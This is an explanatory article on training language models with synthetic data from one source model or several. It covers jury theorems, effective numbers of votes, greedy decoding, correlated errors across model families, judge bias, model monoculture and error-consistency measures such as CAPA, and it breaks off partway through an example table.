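# Synthetic training data from one model or several, and whether mixing sources reduces shared errors

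## What it means to draw training data from one model or several

Synthetic training data is text that one language model (the source model) writes and another (the student model) learns from. Papers also call the source model a "teacher" or "generator". Developers use synthetic data partly because the supply of fresh web text has leveled off, and partly because a model can write in whatever format they ask for. Single-source data comes from one source model, while multi-source data comes from several, often from different model families. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, architecture or training recipe, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

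The usual argument for drawing training data from several models is that every model makes mistakes, but if they make different ones, the mistakes should cancel. How far that is true depends on how the developer combines the sources, what kind of mistakes they make, and which benefit the developer wants.

### From source model to student

The pipeline is much the same everywhere. A developer collects prompts, sends them to a source model, perhaps discards some of the answers, and trains the student model to predict the rest token by token (a token is a word or part of one).

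Synthetic data for pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of general text, is often made by giving a model a web page and an instruction to rewrite it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes this rephrasing from textbook-style generation, where the text is purely synthetic. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models turn web pages into math problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers. They then trained student models on an equal mix of rewritten and original web text. One small model, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote all 486 billion tokens (1.35 billion samples) of their final dataset, so any habit of that model can recur throughout it.

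Fine-tuning comes later, uses far less text, and teaches particular behavior such as reasoning in steps. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested each stage of a pipeline for producing fine-tuning data in more than 1,000 experiments. They gathered math, code and science questions, kept those that a model rated as difficult or answered at length, had the source model answer each question 16 times, and trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the results. They also tried filtering the answers, for instance by keeping only those that agreed with the majority. No filter improved results enough to justify discarding data, so they did not filter the answers in the final set of 1.2 million examples. Training on answers from QwQ-32B produced better models than training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scores higher on average on the tests.

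Distillation, in its original sense, transfers probabilities as well as answers. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of an image of a cat to which the source assigns probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. Training pushes the student toward all four numbers, so it also learns that this cat looks rather like a fox. With M sources, the standard method averages their probabilities first:

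p(y | x) = w₁p₁(y | x) + … + w_M p_M(y | x)

Here x is the input, y a possible answer, and the weights w add up to 1. If two equally weighted sources give "fox" probabilities of 0.20 and 0.60, the student's target is 0.40. A biased source makes the targets less accurate, and averaging reduces this effect only if the other sources don't share its bias. For language models, matching probabilities over every possible text is intractable, so a common shortcut is to have the source write an answer and train the student on it. "Distillation" now refers to both matching probabilities and this kind of fine-tuning on synthetic text.

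### Three arrangements that all count as diverse sources

In a mixed dataset, one of several models answers each prompt. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, took about 13,500 prompts from Dolly, a dataset of questions with human answers, and split them at random into four equal parts. For their smaller student, Llama-3.1-8B, the four parts went to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B itself. In the single-source version, Llama answered every prompt. Either way, each prompt gets only one answer, so no step compares answers to the same question, and Gemma's mistakes enter the data along with its correct answers. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) describes the same arrangement for step-by-step reasoning, with a ratio that sets each source's share. The hope is that a blend of reasoning styles makes the student's reasoning more robust.

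Mixing data from several models changes more than the number of sources. On the Dolly prompts, Falcon3-10B averaged 165 tokens per answer and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 254, and the models also differ in style and safety training. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of source diversity from these differences. Their single-source Llama-3.1-8B was also trained on its own output, which is a special case of having one source.

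Voting or selection gives each prompt to all the models and keeps one answer. In *Context-CoT* (2026), six models from different developers each answer every question once. A simple filter removes malformed answers, and a judge model (a model that scores, labels or filters the output of other models) checks the rest against a hidden rubric. A last step picks the answer that suits the student. Selection can then discard one model's mistake and keep another's correct answer, provided the judge can tell them apart.

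Some variants keep or combine answers from several sources. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) includes a baseline in which another model, GPT5-mini, merges the complete reasoning of several sources into one text. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) pools all the verified answers from up to nine sources. The pools often beat the single best source, but a pool of nine also has nine times as many answers per question, so the comparison doesn't show that diversity caused the gain. Even with the extra answers, the pools did worse than selecting answers to match the student's current state of learning.

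Repeated sampling uses one model many times, as Guha and colleagues did to get their 16 answers per question. The answers differ because a language model chooses each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A setup described as "multi-teacher" may still work this way. In one of the two multi-teacher configurations in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, the teachers share an architecture and differ only in temperature, at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The other configuration uses teachers of different architectures, and only that one is multi-source in the sense that matters for shared mistakes.

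"Source" can also mean where the questions come from. Guha and colleagues found that drawing code questions from the 16 best collections gave a lower average score (36.4) than drawing them from the best two (41.3). DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in both cases, so the experiment did not test the effect of mixing source models.

### Random and systematic errors

If a model answers the same question 20 times, a random error will appear in only some of the answers. A systematic error will appear in all or nearly all of them, so taking more samples only produces more copies of it.

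Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested whether models repeat their wrong answers. They took a model's most likely answer to a factual question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted a "self-consistent" error, and they counted any other wrong answer as "inconsistent". Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The test probably undercounts errors that are systematic in practice, because it classes an error as inconsistent even if the model gives the same wrong answer 15 times out of 16.

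A question about washing a car gives an example of such an error. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked models current in early 2026 this question ten times each through Opper, a company that provides access to many models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose walking all ten times. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked the same model with the distance set at 100 meters and got 0 correct answers in 20. A training set with 16 samples per question from this model would very likely contain 16 recommendations to walk, so a majority vote among them would also choose walking.

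The model has the relevant knowledge, since it was right in 85% of trials when Jo's prompt made it spell out the situation and the task before answering. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the failure to salience, with the stated distance drawing the model away from the unstated requirement that the car must come along. The error is therefore systematic for a given model and way of asking, and a developer who collects data with bare prompts will collect the same error repeatedly.

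GPT-5 was right in seven runs of ten and Kimi K2.5 in five, so their errors are at least partly random. Of the 53 models, five were right in every run and 33 in none. Of 10,000 people given the same forced choice, 71.5% correctly said drive, so some people make the error too. In a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models still recommended walking.

A second source may repeat the first one's mistakes. The 33 models that failed the question include GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and every Llama and Mistral model in the test. A developer could use one model from each of those four families and get only wrong answers, supported by the same reasons about short distances and saved fuel. But this is one trick question, and it drew attention because so many models failed it. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on ordinary factual questions. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same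 error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

A partly shared error also affects the three arrangements differently. Three of the six source models in *Context-CoT* were in Wunderlich's test, where DeepSeek v3.2 was right once in ten runs, Kimi K2.5 five times and GLM-4.7 six times. These rates are rough because they rest on ten runs each, but they imply that about 40% of the answers in an even mix would be right, that a majority vote of the three would be right about 35% of the time, and that at least one of the three would be right about 82% of the time. A selector can therefore do much better than a mix if it recognizes the right answer. It may also need to check the reasoning. Sonar Pro, a model from the search company Perplexity, gave the right answer, driving, in four of ten runs, but on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing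 food pollutes.

### Perplexity

Much of the research on synthetic data relies on a measure called perplexity (unrelated to the company), which captures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last probability were 1/1000 instead, the perplexity would be the cube root of 8,000, or 20. A single surprising token can dominate the result, so researchers often report medians or remove outliers.

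Schaffelder and Gatt measured how well Llama-3.1-8B predicted the answers in their training sets. Its median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of the other small models and 7.04 on those of humans. Text from other model families is therefore harder for a model to predict than its own, but much easier than human text.

Whether low perplexity is good depends on who wrote the text. On human writing, it means that the model can still predict how people write. On a student's output, scored by the model the student started from, it can mean that the student has narrowed to what that model already found most likely. Scored this way, Llama-3.1-8B's output had an average perplexity of 1.30 before any fine-tuning. Single-source training lowered it to 1.26, multi-source training raised it to 1.38, and training on human answers raised it to 2.68. The higher figures suggest more variety,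 though an unfamiliar style or rambling would raise them too. Perplexity also doesn't measure truth. A model that gives the token "walk" a probability of 0.99 scores about 1.01 on that token, close to the minimum of 1, whether or not "walk" is correct.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

Mixing sources might make the student's output more varied, improve its accuracy, slow its decline over repeated rounds of training on model output (model collapse), or make its errors less like those of other models. People who recommend diverse sources often have all four benefits in mind, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

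Training data can be varied even when it all comes from one model. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 math problems written by Qwen 3 with 1,000 by SmolLM2. They found that 115 of Qwen's problems began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Qwen followed the instructions every time and SmolLM2 wrote a complete solution in only 68% of cases, yet models trained on SmolLM2's data scored higher. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's uniformity, which they call template collapse. They also point out that SmolLM2's own training included rewriting tasks, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

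Variety can also rise while accuracy falls. In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that mixing reasoning from several source models across domains such as math and code gave their 7-billion-parameter student higher output entropy (its choices of token were more spread out) but lower test scores than the best single source. They had expected the mix to help the student generalize, and they suspect that the sources' reasoning styles conflicted. The best single source is a demanding comparison, since a developer has to try the candidates to find it, but the result shows that more varied output is not a reliable sign of better answers.

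Resistance to collapse concerns what happens over many rounds of training. A student model could keep a rich vocabulary through ten generations and still make the same mistake in each one, such as advising someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash, in different words each time.

Independence of errors is the easiest of the four to confuse with accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If they miss the same ten, they fail together ten times. If their errors are independent, the expected number of joint failures is one. Each model's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so accuracy scores cannot distinguish shared errors from independent ones. If both models improve to 95 correct but still miss the same five questions, neither can correct the other's remaining errors.

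Correlated errors coincide across models more often than independent errors would, so testing one student cannot reveal them. A mixture might well give a student a broader set of influences than any single source could. But if several developers train on the same mixture, their students will share those influences and may make the same mistakes.

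## What theory predicts when sources are mixed or put to a vote

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave an exact form to the claim that mistakes cancel. He considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the members vote independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased toward the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most come up correct.

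The majority quickly becomes more reliable as voters are added. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that if n independent voters are each right with probability p > ½, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). For 25 voters who are each right 80% of the time, this bound is about 1%. If p is below ½, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, as happens with extra samples from a model that usually fails the car-wash question.

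Independence is the harder premise to satisfy. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because of common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods. If one voter errs, a misleading common cause is more likely to be present, so the others are more likely to err too. For language models, overlapping training text and a badly worded question would both be common causes.

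When we consider one question at a time, separate runs of the same model are independent because they differ only by chance. But the theorem also requires competence, meaning that each run is right more often than wrong on that question, and on misleading questions it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension, because holding more circumstances fixed makes independence more plausible and competence less plausible.

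### The effective number of votes

Suppose k sources each estimate the same number. Their errors average zero, have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and correlate with one another at ρ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The variance of their average contains one term of σ² for each source and one term of ρσ² for each of the k(k−1) ordered pairs, all divided by k²:

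variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k−1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/k]

Adding sources shrinks (1−ρ)/k toward zero but doesn't change ρ. A bias common to all the sources would add further error. The formula also applies to right-or-wrong answers, for which σ² is p(1−p). *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies it to the share of correct votes in a panel of models. As the panel grows, the variance of that share approaches p(1−p)ρ instead of zero.

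If n sources were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent voters would carry as much information as the correlated panel:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Four sources with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 4/2.2, or about 1.8, independent votes. Sixteen sources at the same correlation are worth 2.3, and the limit for any number of sources is 1/ρ, or 2.5. Two sources with a correlation of only 0.1 are also worth 1.8 votes, so a developer can gain as much from two less similar sources as from four similar ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applies this formula, known in statistics as the Kish effective sample size, to a panel of nine judge models and finds that they are worth two independent votes.

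### What correlation does to a majority vote

Suppose three sources are each wrong on 20% of questions with two options. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8% of questions and exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, so a majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. If their errors are identical, the vote is still wrong on 20%.

Between those extremes, the effective number of votes is only a rough guide to majority accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts one into the other by assuming that the number of correct votes follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. But Zhang (2026) points out in *Unanimously Bullish* that the correlations between pairs of voters don't determine how accurate a majority of three will be, because the same correlations can occur with different chances of all three being right.

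Majority-vote error can differ widely between sets of sources with the same accuracies and pairwise correlations. Suppose each of three sources is wrong on 20% of questions, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.4. Any two sources are then both wrong on 10.4% of questions. If the third is also wrong whenever two are, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of questions, the same rate as with independent errors. If instead nearly all errors are shared by exactly two sources, the three pairs fail on mostly different questions, and the majority is wrong on 29.6%, more than any single source.

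Some errors may persist no matter how many sources vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a minimum error rate by assuming that each source's answer depends on a score with a shared part and a private part. In a large panel, the private parts cancel out but the shared part remains. If each source is right 80% of the time and the scores (not the errors) correlate at 0.4, the vote of even a very large panel is wrong on about 9% of questions.

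Correlation alone doesn't put a floor on the error rate of a majority vote, though. Aksu proves that a floor exists exactly when the shared causes can push the panel's accuracy below chance. Suppose every source is always right on half the questions and has an independent 40% chance of error on each of the others. Each source is wrong 20% of the time overall, and the errors correlate at 0.25, which caps the effective number of votes at four. Yet most of a large panel will be right even on the harder half, so the accuracy of its majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows.

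Concentrating the same errors on fewer questions reverses the result. If each source has an 80% chance of error on a quarter of the questions and is always right on the rest, it is still wrong 20% of the time, but a large panel's vote will be wrong on the whole quarter, or 25% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions where most sources are right and hurts where most are wrong, and a single correlation averaged over all questions can hide which is happening.

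### Why mixing is not voting

In a mixed dataset, only one source answers each prompt, so there is no vote. If the three sources above each answer a random third of the prompts, the expected share of wrong labels is the average of their error rates, (20% + 20% + 20%)/3 = 20%. This holds whether their errors are independent or identical, because the average doesn't depend on how often the sources fail on the same question. If their error rates were 10%, 20% and 30%, the expected share would still be 20%, twice that of the best source alone.

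Correlation does change where the wrong labels fall. Suppose the questions belong to many types, such as unit conversions or date calculations, and each of the three sources always fails on a different fifth of the types and always succeeds on the rest. Every label is then correct on 40% of types. On the other 60%, one source is wrong and two are right, so a third of the labels are wrong. Overall, 20% of labels are still wrong, but correct labels are now in the majority for every type.

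A student trained on this data can learn which answer is most frequent for each type, and that answer is the correct one. If it always gives its most likely answer (greedy decoding, or a temperature of 0), it can get every type right. If it samples answers according to the probabilities it learned, it is wrong 20% of the time, the same rate as in its training data.

| How the three sources' failures overlap | Wrong labels in the mixture | Student that gives its most likely answer | Student that samples |
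|---|---|---|---|
| Each fails on a different fifth of types | 20% | 0% wrong | 20% wrong |
| Each fails on 20% of types, independently | 20% | 10.4% wrong | 20% wrong |
| All fail on the same fifth of types | 20% | 20% wrong | 20% wrong |

Greedy decoding can thus make the student's answers match a majority vote of the sources, even though the developer never took one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this more generally in *Transcendence*. They assume that a randomly chosen source labels each input and that the student learns the resulting distribution perfectly. The student's output distribution is then the average of the sources' distributions. Sampling from it can never beat the best source, because the expected score is the average of the sources' scores. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most common answer. As the temperature approaches zero, this amounts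 to a majority vote, which can beat every source.

Some of this benefit doesn't require several sources. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a student can outperform a single source whose errors are random. If one source answers every type correctly 80% of the time and errs at random otherwise, the correct answer is the most frequent one, and a greedy student can recover it from that source's data alone. The case for mixing depends on sources having systematic errors that differ between them.

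If all the sources share a systematic error, their answers contain no correct labels to recover. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove a related result for a class of statistical models called kernel methods. In the setting they construct, the error of a student trained to match a biased source stays above a fixed level however large the sample. Their alternative method uses the source to estimate the student's errors on data with real labels, and it can remove the bias. It needs those labels, so a developer with only model-written answers couldn't use it.

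### Two tests of the theory

Zhang and colleagues tested their prediction on chess, with human players as the sources. They trained small language models to predict the next move in online games, limiting each training set to players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on the two weaker groups reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their data. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

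Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third dataset was not varied enough. In common positions, the players' choices of move were most spread out in the 1000 set, less so in the 1300 set, and least in the 1500 set. This fits the theory, but the three groups also differ in strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, near-greedy play raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average but by more than five in some positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly play sensibly and blunder in different places.

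Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, controlled the errors directly by building a network of facts about fictional entities and giving each simulated source its own copy with a random selection of facts replaced by false ones. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sentences generated by the sources. With 100 sources that each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the sources.

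The jury theorem's threshold of one half doesn't apply here because the queries have many possible answers. The correct answer can be the most frequent with only a fifth of the votes, since the false facts are spread over many wrong answers. This requires that the errors don't coincide, which Abreu and colleagues ensured by drawing them at random. They acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

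### What the greedy student needs

The result for greedy students assumes that each source is equally likely to answer any question, that training data is unlimited and that the student can fit any pattern. In practice, a student trains on a limited number of examples, and the sources' answers act as votes only if it treats similar questions answered by different sources as the same type. If it memorizes the questions separately, it learns the label each one came with instead of the most common answer.

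The student must also be unable to tell the sources apart, or at least must not use the difference. Each token it predicts depends on the text so far. For a student that has learned a mixture perfectly, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | text so far) = Σᵢ P(source i | text so far) × Pᵢ(answer | text so far)

where Pᵢ is the probability under source i. At the start of a response, the student may give all the sources equal weight. If it then writes an opening that only one source would use, nearly all the weight shifts to that source, and the student will go on to give that source's answer, including its systematic mistakes. Greedy decoding then picks the most common opening and not necessarily the most common conclusion. The risk is greatest for step-by-step reasoning, where hundreds of tokens in a recognizable style can come before the answer.

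Students do pick up such cues. Zhang and colleagues found that their chess model's internal representations reflected who was playing as well as the state of the game. The model still outplayed its sources, so recognizing them to some degree doesn't rule out the benefit. A developer could also have the student write many complete responses and take a vote on their final answers. In theory this restores the majority vote even if the student has learned each source's habits separately, but it takes more computation each time someone uses the model.

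Relaxing the first assumption, that each source is equally likely to answer any question, can improve the result. If each of the three sources avoided the fifth of types it fails on, the mixture would contain no wrong labels, and even a student that samples would be right every time. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. For two sources a and b, they show that a sampling student can beat both only if

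E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is a source's expected score on a question, g is the probability that it supplies the answer, and E is the average over test questions. On average, in other words, each source has to supply more of the answers where it is the better of the two. In their experiments, sources that each knew just 1% or 10% of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect student, provided there were enough of them and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

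People tend to do this matching unprompted. For example, lawyers comment on law more than cryptographers do. A source model answers whatever prompt it receives, so the developer has to match models to prompts. Fang and colleagues describe methods that weight each source by its confidence or its disagreement with the others on a given input. These methods can fail on systematic errors, because a source may be confidently wrong, and several sources may agree on the same wrong answer.

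### Why a mixture is wider, and why that may not help

Mixed data usually looks more varied, and the law of total variance explains why. If S is the source that happened to write an answer Y, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread within each source, and the second is the spread between the sources' averages. The second can't be negative, so a mixture is at least as wide as its average source, and wider whenever the sources' averages differ. The same inequality holds for entropy. Neither term depends on the correct answer.

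Suppose the correct answer to a numerical question is 100. Source A's answers average 104, source B's average 110, and both have a standard deviation of 2. The variance within each source is 4 and the variance between their averages is 9, so an even mixture has a variance of 13, more than three times that of either source. But the mixture's average is 107, which is further from the truth than A's. The mean squared error is 4² + 2² = 20 for A, 10² + 2² = 104 for B, and 62 for the mixture, halfway between them.

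If the developer instead asks both sources the same question and averages their answers, the error falls to 51, assuming that their random variation is independent. The difference of 11 is what Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the ambiguity of an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are combined). For predictions q₁ to q_m of a true value y, with average q̄, their decomposition is

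(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individual models, and the second is the ambiguity, which measures how far they disagree. In the example, 62 − 11 = 51. Averaging subtracts the sources' disagreement from the error, while a mixture keeps it in the data as extra spread. Using A alone gives an error of 20, which is lower than that of either the average or the mixture.

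Krogh and Vedelsby noted that a million identical networks provide no more information than one. They also warned that low ambiguity does not imply low error, since networks with the same bias will agree. The ambiguity doesn't involve y, so a developer can measure it without knowing any correct answers but can't use it to detect a mistake that all the sources make.

Researchers often cite the decomposition to explain why ensembles work in general. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, object that this version holds only for squared error and simple averaging. They derive similar decompositions for several other measures of error, but for right-or-wrong scoring they find that the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answer. Outvoting one of three sources helps if that source is wrong and hurts if it is right, even though the amount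 of disagreement is the same. Wood and colleagues therefore argue against maximizing diversity for its own sake, because a source that differs from the others by being less accurate can add more error than its disagreement removes.

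## How often different language models make the same mistake

A second source model can correct more of the first model's mistakes if the two rarely get the same question wrong and, when they do, give different wrong answers. Matching wrong answers do more harm because votes for the same answer add up instead of being split.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, for each pair of models, how often the two picked the same option on questions they both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. HELM, a Stanford project, had answers from 71 models to 14,042. The newest models in the study date from 2024.

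HELM's questions have four options, so two models that each pick a wrong option at random would match a third of the time. Most of Hugging Face's questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%. On average, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some questions mislead nearly all models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on which baseline a researcher picks.

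Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which handles images as well as text, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed, which is unsurprising for closely related models. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between these two models. A developer who used both in order to draw on different companies' models would get practically the same errors from each.

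Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to their agreement on wrong answers when the other features stay the same. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither a developer nor an architecture still gave the same wrong answer to roughly 40% of the questions they both got wrong, about three times the chance rate. Choosing sources from different model families therefore removes only part of the agreement.

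Accuracy mattered too, and on HELM it mattered more than the developer did. A shared developer added only 2.2 points to predicted agreement on HELM, but agreement rose from 60% to 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The same change in accuracy added 5 points on Hugging Face. The features in the regression explain about a third of the variation in agreement between pairs on Hugging Face and three fifths on HELM, so much of it remains unexplained.

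The most accurate models' remaining errors also match most often, which complicates the choice of source models. This doesn't mean that accurate models share more errors in total. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on the same 25% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on the same 10% and give the same wrong answer on three quarters. The weak pair gives the same wrong answer on 12.5% of all questions and the strong pair on 7.5%. The strong pair is still better, but a larger share of its joint mistakes will look like consensus.

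In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 the same 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. All four models were wrong on 172 questions, and because the questions were yes-or-no, their wrong answers necessarily matched. Nearly 44% of these shared errors were about whether a script had a religious use. The models were about four times as likely to wrongly credit a script with a feature as to overlook one. Across the ten kinds of question, the models' error patterns correlated at 0.85 to 0.98.

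Models may also be confident in the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model picked the same wrong option, both tended to be confident in it. This evidence is weak because the main comparison included only 12 such questions and the rate of matching was not statistically significant. If the pattern holds up, filtering out low-confidence answers would leave many shared mistakes in the data.

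### Judges, job applicants and model monoculture

Shared errors distort any process that treats agreement as a sign of truth. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each answer key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that produced it, especially models from the same company.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and another model answers 60 correctly. They are both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of those 15, as they would by chance, the judge credits the model with 55 + 5 = 60 correct answers, which is its true score. If they give the same wrong answer on 60%, the judge credits it with 55 + 9 = 64. Models more accurate than the judge lose credit, because the judge marks them wrong whenever they are right and the judge is wrong.

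The wider concern is model monoculture, in which many systems rely on the same or similar models and so tend to fail together. The name comes from farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the entire harvest. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the idea for algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier but independent judgments would.

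In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure called outcome homogenization, the extent to which different systems reject the same people. They hypothesized that systems that share a component, such as a base model or training data, will produce more similar outcomes. A synthetic dataset that many developers use would be such a component.

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated job market. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each simulated firm then interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. The researchers measured systemic exclusion, the share of applicants whom no firm interviews.

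If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random and interviewed the top quarter, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same people, and 75% would get none. When the firms used models chosen at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been unsuitable. The share was slightly higher when all the firms used models from one company, or the latest model from each company, but in both cases it was much closer to 20% than to 75%.

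Sharing a model has effects beyond excluding applicants, because firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill. In a second simulation, each of 30 firms hired one of 60 applicants, and any applicant with several offers took the best. A shared model helped the applicants who were hired, because top-ranked applicants got offers from many firms and could choose between them. It also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applicants who sent 30 applications were only about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

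Of the model-based options, a single randomly chosen model was the worst for the firms because it left more of the best-qualified applicants without a job. Firms did best using the latest model from each of the five companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their higher accuracy outweighed this. A developer choosing source models faces the same trade-off between accuracy and independence.

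Philosophers disagree about how bad monoculture is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that it raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and concludes that the other objections to it have some force but aren't decisive. Much of that debate is about fairness to individuals, but for training data the more pressing problem is errors that comparing models can't reveal.

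### Error consistency and CAPA

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Kim and colleagues did so by ignoring every question that either model got right. Another method, called error consistency, keeps all the questions and subtracts the overlap one would expect from the accuracies alone. Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of two models, and c is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, then

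expected overlap = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (c − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

If two models are each 90% accurate and make errors independently, we expect them to be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, so an overlap of 82% gives an error consistency of 0. A value of 1 means the models succeed and fail on exactly the same questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how sure each model is. They propose replacing it with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own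 probabilities. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement.

The expected agreement assumes that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has n options,

expected agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

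CAPA also works without probabilities, by giving the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. Here are two models' answers to five questions with four options each:

| Question | Correct answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | B | B |
| 4 | D | A | A |
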